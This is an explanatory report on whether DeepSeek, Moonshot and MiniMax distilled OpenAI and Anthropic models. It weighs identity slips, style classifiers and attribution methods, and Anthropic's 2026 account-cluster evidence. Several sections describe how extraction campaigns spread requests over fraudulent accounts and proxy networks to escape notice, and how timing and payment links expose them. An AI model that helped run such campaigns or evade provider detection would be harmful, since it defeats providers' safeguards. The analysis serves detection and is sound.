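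Contamination weakens DeepSeek's defence in one respect, because reinforcement learning of this kind needs a base model that already gets some answers right. If the model solves a problem 15% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or 93%. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is only 15%. When every attempt fails, all get the same accuracy score, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati makes a similar point about good initial guesses in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The article adds that V3-Base may have guessed well partly because of what DeepSeek scraped from the web, possibly including OpenAI's outputs. R1-Zero is thus good evidence that DeepSeek could do without o1's reasoning, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's models contributed nothing.

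### How strong the case is

| Link | January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Plausible, on anonymous accounts of what Microsoft believed | Strong, though OpenAI has not published how it identified the employees |
| Collection | Suspected from the volume of data | Probable, given the reported grading, filtering and code |
| Use | Asserted by Sacks without details | Likely for some of DeepSeek's data preparation, unproved for R1's reasoning |
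| Effect | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence that DeepSeek accessed OpenAI's models has improved most. OpenAI has twice told Congress in its own name that DeepSeek employees were behind the activity, which is stronger evidence than an anonymous account of Microsoft's suspicion. In February 2026, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek of harvesting outputs from Claude. That accusation makes the general pattern more believable, though it isn't direct evidence about OpenAI's models.

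The two companies' statements about whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs conflict only over R1's reasoning. OpenAI has claimed a resemblance without describing it, while DeepSeek has specifically denied the use and published a method that could work without o1. University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* judged it likely that DeepSeek had distilled a strong model such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but it argued from widely available methods and from incentives that every AI developer has.

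The evidence on how much distillation helps has barely changed. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models but thought it unclear from public information how much this helps them. Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, added that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't reproduce a whole model. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (Just Security, 2026), which advocates sanctions, concedes that the gain in capability is difficult to measure from outside, yet calls it "now clear" that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". For R1, that conclusion would need evidence of how much worse the model would have been without OpenAI's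 outputs, and nobody has published any.

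## Identity slips and writing style as evidence of copying

OpenAI kept its evidence against DeepSeek private, but one possible sign of copying was public. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* confirmed this with its own tests. V3 identified itself as a version of GPT-4 from 2023 and answered a question about DeepSeek's API with instructions for OpenAI's. According to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*, the researcher Lucas Beyer asked the model what it was eight times, and it answered ChatGPT five times.

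An identity slip is a language model's false statement about what it is or who built it. A model has no memory of who built it, so it completes the sentence "I am ..." with whatever name its training made most likely. Training on another company's outputs is one way to make the wrong name likely, but not the only one, so a slip alone does not prove copying.

### Slips that point the wrong way

When asked in Chinese what model it is, Google's Gemini-Pro has identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Few people would conclude from this that Google distilled Baidu's model.

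*Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports how often 190 models gave such answers to eight short questions, like "Who are you?", asked in eight languages, five times each. About 60% of the models gave another model's name at least once. Wrong names made up about 8% of all answers, but the median model gave one less than 1% of the time.

Claude models also misidentified themselves. Asked in Chinese which company had developed it, one replied that it was Qwen, from Alibaba Cloud. In a Russian answer, Claude said it was DeepSeek-V3. Claude Opus 4.8 made such slips only in Chinese, and about as often through Anthropic's own API as through an intermediary, so they can't be explained by a reseller secretly substituting a Chinese model. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier sweep of 102 models, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT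 on one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek on another. If slips proved copying, these answers would prove that Anthropic had distilled models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

### Why a model gives the wrong name

Web text is probably the most general cause of identity slips. A model that trains on pages containing chatbot answers learns what AI assistants are usually called. At first that name was nearly always ChatGPT. As other chatbots spread, the most likely name came to depend on the language, and *Who do LLMs self-identify as* suggests that AI-written Chinese text is now much more likely to come from DeepSeek. This would explain Claude's slips in Chinese and would also fit the Qwen2.5 models, which slipped often in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, their developer's language.

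Developers usually correct the habit late in training with examples in which the model states its proper name. If they use few examples, or examples in only one language, the model can still give the wrong name. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, which only continue text, with the finished versions that companies tune to follow instructions. Under prompts designed to break down a model's trained identity, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B identified itself as another model in 29% of attempts and the finished version in 8%. For Qwen2.5 72B, the rate fell from 21% to zero. The paper took this to mean that base models are more distilled, but a simpler explanation is that they had not yet been trained to state their own names.

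System prompts, the instructions an operator places before the user's message, can also produce or hide a slip. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a suitable system prompt made every substitute model in the test identify itself as the model it had replaced. A screenshot from an app is therefore poor evidence of copying, and both sweeps excluded services that added hidden instructions.

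Distillation can cause identity slips because a teacher model's answers sometimes contain its name. The best sign of this is a wrong name that stays the same. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95% to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names in 88% of its answers, but they covered more than a dozen identities, which suggests that it had no settled identity. The instruction-tuned OLMo models consistently named ChatGPT. For OLMo 2 there is a documented reason, as Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, because its developers fine-tuned it on GPT-4o's responses. But a model could also consistently name ChatGPT because of text from the web, where that name was the default for a long time.

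A developer that wants to hide distillation can delete every collected answer that contains the teacher's name, or train the student to give its own name afterwards. The absence of slips is therefore weak evidence that no distillation took place. DeepSeek seems to have done neither. Tian found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, nearly two years after the embarrassment over V3. This could mean that DeepSeek has nothing to hide or just doesn't care.

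### Two attempts to measure copying

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic survey of identity slips. The researchers asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, and seven models slipped. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, did not slip, although it had earlier referred a user to an OpenAI developer page. By the time of the survey, it gave the same stock reply to every identity question, so iFlytek had evidently fixed the problem.

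Li and colleagues then asked whether the models that misidentified themselves were copies. They compared how often different models used nouns, verbs and other word classes, found clear differences, and concluded that the slips were hallucinations. The differences are reasonable evidence that the models were not ChatGPT sold under another name, but much weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained on 100,000 GPT answers would still be a different model with its own word frequencies. Li and colleagues also assumed from the start that the developers were acting in good faith.

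Lee and colleagues used two scores to measure distillation. For the identity score, software repeatedly rewrote its questions to get each model to contradict its trained identity. DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus slipped most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao hardly slipped. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another model in 25% of attempts, but only 7% when Lee and colleagues excluded prompts containing identity-related words. The prompts may therefore have suggested some of the false identities.

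For the other score, a judge model rated how similar each model's answers were to GPT-4o's, on a scale of 1 to 5. An older version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.74 and Doubao 3.72. Lee and colleagues treat high similarity as a sign of distillation, but two models can give similar answers to a mathematics problem because both are right. The two scores also disagree on Qwen2.5 72B, which never slipped in its finished version but scored 4.14 for similarity, slightly above DeepSeek-V3.

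Doubao's result is the most instructive. Judged by the scores alone, Doubao would be among the models least likely to have been developed with GPT-generated data, but ByteDance has admitted using such data early in the project. ByteDance may have stopped early enough to leave no trace in the version that Lee and colleagues tested.

### How a style test works

A stylistic fingerprint is a set of statistical habits in a model's wording, formatting or reasoning. It is harder to remove than a name, and testing for it usually takes five steps:

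1. Send the same prompts to the suspect, to the possible teachers and to some control models. Each prompt should start a fresh conversation, because Tian found that a model continuing another model's conversation drifts towards that model's style.
2. Turn the answers into comparable data, either by counting features such as phrases and grammatical patterns or by training a classifier to predict which model wrote each answer.
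3. Check the classifier on new answers from the models it already knows.
4. Give it the suspect's answers, which it has never seen, and record which known model it names.
5. Do the same with control models that cannot have learned from the alleged teacher, for example because their developers finished training before its release. If the classifier names the teacher for these too, its verdict on the suspect means little.

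*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) showed that a classifier can identify which model wrote an answer. The researchers collected 11,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each model. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier was still 88.9% accurate when the words of every answer were shuffled into random order, so much of what distinguishes the models is their word choice. When another model paraphrased the answers, accuracy was 91.4%.

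People are much worse at telling which model wrote a text. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles* reports that the researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models, compared with 50% for guessing. A user's impression that one chatbot sounds like another is therefore very weak evidence of copying.

Accuracy also falls when the candidate models are related. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 59.8% of the time when distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a simpler classifier identified the model family from a single output 80.4% of the time but the individual model only 49.6% of the time. This is a problem for OpenAI's claim about R1, which would be much stronger if R1 resembled o1 in particular rather than GPT models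 in general.

Student models inherit style from their teachers. Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. Before this training, a classifier could tell the two apart 96.5% of the time, and afterwards only 59.8%. They also trained one copy of Qwen on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell those copies apart 98.9% of the time. Distillation can therefore produce resemblance, but an investigator has to infer distillation from resemblance, which is harder.

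### A classifier that cannot answer "none of these"

An ordinary classifier gives a text one raw score, s, for each model it knows, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(model k) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The classifier's probabilities always add up to 100% across the models it knows. Suppose it knows four models and gives a text raw scores of 0.5 for ChatGPT and −2 for each of the others. ChatGPT's probability is then about 80%. Scores of 10.5 and 8 would give the same result, because only the differences between scores matter. The classifier therefore reports which known model fits best, even if all four fit badly and the true author is a fifth model that copied none of them.

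*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a test in which classifiers trained to tell image generators apart were given 10,000 real photographs. One classifier gave FLUX.2, one of the generators, an average probability of 89%. Another, using hand-chosen features, favored a different generator, HiDream.

Text classifiers behave in the same way. Sun and colleagues left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the others, and recorded which of them it named as the source of the missing model's answers. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It also assigned 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers and 55.9% of ChatGPT's to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Sun and colleagues used these figures only to measure similarity. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) name GPT-4 as Phi-4's teacher in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, but someone who read the figures as evidence of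 copying would conclude that ChatGPT had learned from Phi-4. Similarity between two models doesn't show which came first, so an investigator needs release dates or documents to tell.

The best-known style claim against DeepSeek came from a vendor, Copyleaks, which sells software that detects AI-written text. Its researchers, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three classifiers on text from OpenAI, Claude, Gemini and Llama models, and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. On 200,000 test texts from those four families, the combined system wrongly assigned texts to a family at an average rate of just 0.04%. They then gave it answers from four models it had never seen:

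| Model | Labelled OpenAI | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2% | 25.7% |
| Mixtral | 26% | 65% |
| Phi-4 | under 1% | 99.3% |
| Grok-1 | 0% | 100% |

Requiring the classifiers to agree lets the system abstain, which is better than forcing a choice. But three classifiers that have learned the same four model families can still make the same mistake about a fifth. The 0.04% figure applies only to texts from those four families, so it doesn't measure how often the classifiers would mislabel text from an unfamiliar model that copied nothing.

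Phi-4 is the clearest case of writing style failing to reveal a model's training history. It had learned from GPT-4, yet Aimuengheuwa (2025), in *Did DeepSeek-R1 Train on OpenAI's Model?*, reported its result as "99.3% Independence". DeepSeek-R1, whose history was in dispute, did resemble OpenAI's models. Copyleaks tested no model that it knew to be undistilled, so its figures don't establish how often the test misses distillation or how often it falsely detects it. Bitton and colleagues were more careful than the headlines, writing that R1's result raised questions about causes and admitting that they had not examined which features of the text produced it.

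### Tracing a student to its teacher

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests attribution methods on student models whose teachers were known. The team, which includes an OpenAI employee, trained small models on the outputs of three teachers and tried to identify the right teacher from four candidates. The table gives the share of students that each method attributed to the wrong teacher.

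| Method | Taught by Llama 3.3 70B | Taught by Qwen3-8B | Taught by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shared word sequences | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Token probabilities, compared with an earlier version of the student | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two methods that compare only text appear perfect when the teacher was Llama but do worse than guessing when it was GPT-OSS. Their error rates are close to the 0%, 100% and 100% that a method would get by answering "Llama" every time. The method in the last row measures how much the probability the student assigns to a teacher's answers rose between its earlier and later versions. It made no errors here, but an investigator needs the earlier version and access to both versions' token probabilities, and a company that sells only finished text provides neither.

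Jang and colleagues got much better results from text alone. Their method, SCOUT, reduces each answer to its sequence of word classes and measures how far the student's grammar is from each candidate teacher's. It then corrects for the fact that some candidates resemble everybody:

Z = (student's average distance from the candidate − other candidates' average distance from it) / spread of those other distances

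Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student's distance is 0.30 from R1 and 0.28 from Qwen, while the other candidates average 0.40 from R1 and 0.27 from Qwen, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases. Z is then −2 for R1 and +0.2 for Qwen. Although the student is slightly closer to Qwen, SCOUT picks R1 because the student is unusually close to R1 and about as close to Qwen as the other candidates are. SCOUT can also abstain if the best two candidates have scores that are too similar.

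Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that descend from two students of DeepSeek-R1. It traced all twelve to R1 on both mathematics and conversation prompts. An older grammar-based classifier traced nine on mathematics but only one on conversation, and two language models acting as judges each traced at most one on conversation. Rawat and colleagues' method traced none on one set of conversation prompts and four on the other, even when given the right earlier version to compare against.

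SCOUT's score of twelve out of twelve is impressive, but the models come from only two parents and one teacher, so they are far from twelve independent tests. The experiment checked for false accusations on only two base models that had not learned from R1, and SCOUT cleared both. With no errors in two independent trials, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level.

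*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) supports the basic idea with other teachers. Its method, ATLAS, assigned most texts from each of six distilled models to the right teacher's family, with shares from 63.3% to 93.6%. It assigned most texts from two students of GPT to GPT, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. So text alone can sometimes reveal a teacher, at least when one teacher supplied the training answers and is among the candidates. Nobody has shown comparable accuracy on a commercial model with several secret sources. Jang and colleagues point out that an abstention by SCOUT doesn't clear a suspect, because it means only that the available text favours no candidate.

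### How far a slip should move an estimate

The value of a slip depends on how much more often it occurs in distilled models than in others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of distilled models slip in a fixed test and 20% of undistilled models do. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. If an investigator thought before the test that there was a 30% chance of distillation, then:

odds after the slip = (0.30 / 0.70) × 3 ≈ 1.29, or a probability of about 56%

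Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such suspects, 300 are distilled, and 180 of those slip. The other 700 are not distilled, and 140 of those slip. Of the 320 that slip, 180 are distilled, or about 56%. A slip therefore makes distillation somewhat more likely than not, which justifies looking further but not a public accusation. If half of undistilled models slipped, a slip would raise the estimate only from 30% to 34%.

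Nobody knows the true value of the 20% figure, and persistent questioning raises it. In *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, each model answered 320 short questions. A model that slips in 1% of its answers, independently each time, has a 96% chance of slipping at least once in 320. A single slip found after hours of trying is therefore close to worthless as evidence. An investigator should choose the questions in advance, report the rate of slips, and run the same questions on the controls.

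A style match adds less evidence than it seems to, because web pages full of ChatGPT's answers can cause both the slip and the style. If the match had a likelihood ratio of 2 and were independent of the slip, the two together would raise the estimate from 30% to 72%. If such pages caused both, the match would add little evidence beyond the slip.

This evidence can support only one of the four links of proof, use. It can't by itself show unauthorised access, since the teacher's text may have reached the student indirectly. The clearest example is in Jang and colleagues' own experiment. They found R1's style in twelve models, but ten of those came from developers who had added no R1 answers of their own. Those developers had started from a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and published for anyone to download. A provider can rule out some indirect routes by planting marks in its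 text.

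## Anthropic's February 2026 case against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

On 23 February 2026, eleven days after OpenAI's memorandum about DeepSeek, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of harvesting Claude's answers to improve their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. With these figures, outsiders could at least ask whether the amount of data was large enough to matter. OpenAI had published no such figures for DeepSeek.

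Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies broke its rules by using the model at all. Because they could have used false accounts just to get access, those accounts are weaker evidence of distillation than they would be against an American company.

None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. China's Ministry of Commerce later rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, but the ministry was responding to a separate accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3.

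### What the three companies sought

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What Anthropic cited to identify the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, censorship-safe versions of political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
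| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use, orchestration | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, timing that fitted its public product roadmap |

"Agentic" work is work a model does in many steps, for example by running programs and reacting to the results. Orchestration means coordinating several tools or models on one job. In a later phase, Moonshot also tried to obtain Claude's reasoning traces.

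DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, but its prompts reveal the most about their purpose. Some asked Claude for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. These would be useful to a company whose chatbot has to comply with Chinese censorship, but not to a programmer, and Anthropic thought DeepSeek was probably training its models to steer conversations away from such topics. The prompts are good evidence that someone was collecting Claude's answers for training, but they do little to identify DeepSeek, because every Chinese chatbot developer has the same need. The grading requests are more ambiguous, since developers also use strong models to mark tests of their own models without training on the marks.

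The case against each company therefore rests mostly on metadata. Anthropic did not describe these metadata, but an account might carry an email address that a researcher also lists on a public profile. Somebody could have impersonated Moonshot's staff, but 3.4 million exchanges would have been expensive. If the attribution is wrong, a more likely reason is that a real employee used one account for ordinary work while other people used the rest. Moonshot's campaign ran through hundreds of accounts, and Anthropic did not say how many of them matched staff. If 200 did, the attribution is close to certain, but if only two did, it depends almost entirely on how firmly Anthropic could tie the other accounts to those two.

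Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions. It also cited matching network addresses and, in some cases, industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms, but it did not say which cases. A partner's report would greatly strengthen the attribution to DeepSeek, for example, if the partner had identified the company from its own customer records. If the partner had instead searched its logs for addresses supplied by Anthropic, the report would mainly confirm that the same accounts or machines were active on its platform too.

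### From one prompt to a named company

Anthropic's sample prompt, an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, shows how a harmless request can lead a provider to make an accusation of distillation. The numbers in this example are invented.

The provider first sees the prompt in one account, where it looks like ordinary work, and then searches its logs for similar prompts. Software can turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the search also finds reworded versions. Finding 40,000 variants in 300 accounts, all aimed at data analysis, would be suspicious, but a popular app with a built-in prompt would leave the same pattern if each user supplied their own access key.

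Next, the provider looks for links between the accounts and finds that 120 of the 300 pay with the same six cards. Most of these 120 connect from the same few network addresses, and their traffic starts and stops together. Unrelated users would not share cards, so the provider now has an account cluster, a set of accounts that somebody seems to run together. Anthropic reported similar links for DeepSeek, citing shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. It took them as signs of load balancing, which means spreading requests over many accounts to get more work done and attract less attention.

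The last step is to find out who is behind the cluster. Payment details may lead only to a proxy service, a business that resells access and hides the real customer. Anthropic found one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The provider then has to separate the requests by customer and find something that identifies one of those customers. Metadata about staff is very useful for this.

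Mixed traffic also makes the 16 million figure less certain. If that network's 20,000 accounts are among the 24,000, some of their requests came from people unconnected to the three companies. Anthropic did not say whether it had excluded those requests from the figure.

### What timing can reveal

Anthropic also did not explain how it recognises coordinated timing. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes one possible method, which needs only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished.

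Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the whole answer and then sends the next request through another account. At most eight accounts can be busy at once, and the number hardly changes, because an account that falls idle soon hands over to another. Forty independent customers would produce a much more erratic total. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

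R = Var(X₁ + … + X₄₀) / (Var(X₁) + … + Var(X₄₀))

Here Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress, and Var is the variance, which measures how much a number fluctuates. If each account has one request in progress 20% of the time and none otherwise, its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances add up to 6.4. If the accounts belong to independent customers, the variance of the total is also about 6.4, so R is about 1. If the eight programs keep the total steady enough that its variance is 0.64, R falls to 0.1.

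The method works best when another alarm has already identified some of the accounts. Khilar inserted several kinds of pool into real traffic from between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts, gave the method 20% of each pool's accounts, and had it rank all the others by how likely they were to belong. Within 20 minutes, a randomly chosen member of the pool ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92% to 100% of the time.

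One of the pools imitated a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts, and its timing looked just like a distillation campaign's. Khilar writes, "Timing shows that accounts share machinery, not why." The same is true of a shared card or network address. Such links help establish that one operator controls the accounts, but evidence of the operator's purpose has to come from the prompts.

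### Why a single account reveals little

Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account. A programmer with a coding assistant can send that many requests in a few days. Anthropic did not publish the dates of the campaigns, but if they lasted three months, the average account would have sent about seven requests a day.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely. Moonshot sent 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 per account. The remaining accounts, roughly 23,000 used by DeepSeek and MiniMax, averaged fewer than 600 exchanges each. Moonshot's accounts would have been easier to notice individually, but they were of several types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic says this made it harder to see that they were connected.

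Earlier research did not prepare providers well for this. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), established methods for judging users assume that an attacker's account contains the whole extraction effort and an innocent account contains none of it. The paper instead compares stretches of incoming traffic, which may come from many users, with stretches known to be harmless. This can reveal extraction even when no account stands out, but the provider still has to find the accounts responsible.

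Judging accounts individually also produces too many false accusations, even with an excellent detector. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 of a provider's 1 million accounts belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 990 distillers' accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers.

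Links between accounts can change this result substantially. Suppose the provider acts only when a flagged account shares a payment method with another flagged account, as 90% of the guilty ones and 1% of the innocent ones do. That leaves 891 guilty accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so 90% are guilty. If the provider also requires coordinated timing, with the same two rates, about 802 guilty accounts and one innocent account remain. Nearly 99.9% are then guilty, but the provider has missed 198 of the distillers' 1,000 accounts.

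This calculation works only if the two links are independent, meaning that innocent accounts that share a card are no more likely than other innocent accounts to show coordinated timing. Often they are more likely to. For example, a small software firm might pay for ten accounts with one card and run them all from the same program. If half of the 100 innocent accounts that share a card also show coordinated timing, 50 of them remain instead of one, and the guilty share falls to 94%. The mistakes also come in groups, so those 50 accounts could belong to five firms that each lose all access at once.

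Anthropic has since published an error rate for a different task, blocking attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1% per request, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. At a rate of 0.1%, an ordinary customer who sent 670 requests would have about a 49% chance of setting off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999⁶⁷⁰), assuming the errors were independent. A single alarm is therefore a poor reason to close an account, though it may justify blocking the request.

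Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many innocent accounts it has closed as suspected distillers. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans of every kind in the second half of 2025 and reversed about 1,700 decisions, or roughly 3%. But Anthropic was reviewing its own decisions, and some wrongly banned customers may not have appealed. Missed distillers are even harder to count. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new measures reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%, but that figure can't include campaigns Anthropic never noticed.

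### MiniMax, caught before release

MiniMax was responsible for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before the company had released the model it was training. This let Anthropic watch the requests as they arrived instead of searching old logs afterward.

When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Whoever controlled the requests evidently wanted the newest teacher model and could switch a large operation quickly. But ordinary customers also move to new models, and a coding tool may change its default on launch day. To judge whether the shift was unusual, we would need to know what share of other customers' coding traffic moved in the same 24 hours. Anthropic must have that figure but did not publish it.

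The match with MiniMax's public product roadmap is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an AI company releases something every six weeks, any burst of requests will fall within three weeks of a release, no matter who sent it. The match would be stronger evidence if the content of the requests also fit, for instance if requests about one unusual skill stopped just before MiniMax launched a product built around it, but Anthropic gave no such detail.

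Anthropic did not name the MiniMax model either. One candidate is M2, which Willison says was released on 27 October 2025. Another is M2.5, which was released on 12 February 2026, a week after Claude Opus 4.6, according to LLM Stats' *Model Comparison*. If Opus 4.6 was the new model MiniMax redirected its traffic to, M2.5 could have learned from it only in the last days of training.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, states that MiniMax used several Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve M2. But the models listed include Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, after M2 was out. The agencies may have meant a later version in the same series.

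Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's campaign before the model launched, which gave it an unusual chance to look for evidence that MiniMax had trained on the answers it collected. Anthropic knew which answers MiniMax had received and could test the released model for traces of them. It wrote that it had gained "unprecedented visibility" into the process, from data generation to launch, but published no comparison between those answers and the finished model. It also made the accusation only after the launch, so outsiders have to take its word that it noticed the campaign beforehand.

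### Google's report of the same month

Google had described a similar operation on 12 February, the same day as OpenAI's memorandum. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises for users. Google inferred from the wide variety of tasks in the prompts that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

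Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. Google did not name anyone responsible, but it attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. In 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the government-backed hacking groups that it tracks.

Google's report supports Anthropic's on one point, that people were trying to collect the reasoning of leading models on a large scale, but it adds nothing to the case against the three Chinese companies. It does show that a provider needs to know much less to defend itself than to accuse someone. Google could block the attempts based on what the prompts asked for, without knowing who sent them.

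### Is 150,000 exchanges a lot?

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models, gave the most detailed sceptical response. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he argued that 150,000 samples were barely enough for a substantial experiment and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He suspected that a small team was responsible, and that much of DeepSeek didn't know about its work. He also thought it extremely unlikely that Claude had graded answers during live reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek's access was so scattered.

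He is probably right that DeepSeek didn't build a model on this data, but "negligible" may be too strong. A company that picked the best tenth of 150,000 exchanges would have 15,000 examples, more than the few thousand that R1 started with. Whether DeepSeek did this is unknown, and the exchanges served at least three different purposes.

Lambert took Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that they had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

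That estimate may be too high, because coding agents usually send the whole conversation again at every step. If Claude wrote only 1,000 new tokens in an average exchange, the two companies got about 16 billion. This is still a large dataset by Olmo's standard. (Later campaigns were bigger: Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.)

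Having the data doesn't guarantee a better model. Lambert notes that answers from a stronger teacher sometimes make a student worse, and that large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to generate its own attempts, which no teacher can supply. He doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities. Anthropic asserted that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it offered no measurement. It said this while arguing for controls on chip exports, and TechInformed reports that Austin Horng-En Wang of the research organisation RAND suggested the disclosure might have been timed to build a case for such controls. Such a motive would be a reason to examine the claim about distillation's effect more closely, but it has little bearing on whether the accounts existed.

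### Heavy use without training

Other critics questioned whether usage is evidence of training at all. Erik Cambria, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation is "often blurry". The newsletter Latent Space noted that it is hard to tell from API traffic whether a user intends to train a model.

This objection is stronger for MiniMax than it appears from the 13 million exchanges alone. The three US agencies reported that MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development. A coding assistant sends a new request every time it reads a file or runs a test. If 300 engineers each generated 500 requests a day (both numbers are invented), they would reach 13 million in 87 working days, even if nobody saved an answer for training.

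To reply, Anthropic has to rely on the content of the requests. It described huge volumes concentrated on a few skills, highly repetitive structures and prompts that matched what is most valuable for training a model. Engineers' everyday use doesn't look like this, so if Anthropic's description is accurate, collecting training data is by far the best explanation for a large part of the traffic. But Anthropic published only the data analysis prompt, which it called an approximation of those it had seen. It released no figures on how repetitive MiniMax's requests were or what share of them looked like ordinary programming.

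## Resellers, proxy services and account farms

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all reached Claude through proxy services, which Chinese developers often call transfer stations. Most customers of a proxy service are ordinary people who want to use Claude or GPT, so a distiller can easily hide among them.

### Who buys and who sells

Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that buyers in China include professors, students, tech workers, hobbyists and companies that route internal work through a proxy. Some of the companies are large, such as Ant, the Chinese payments group, which had reached Claude Code through "workarounds", according to the Financial Times report relayed in The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

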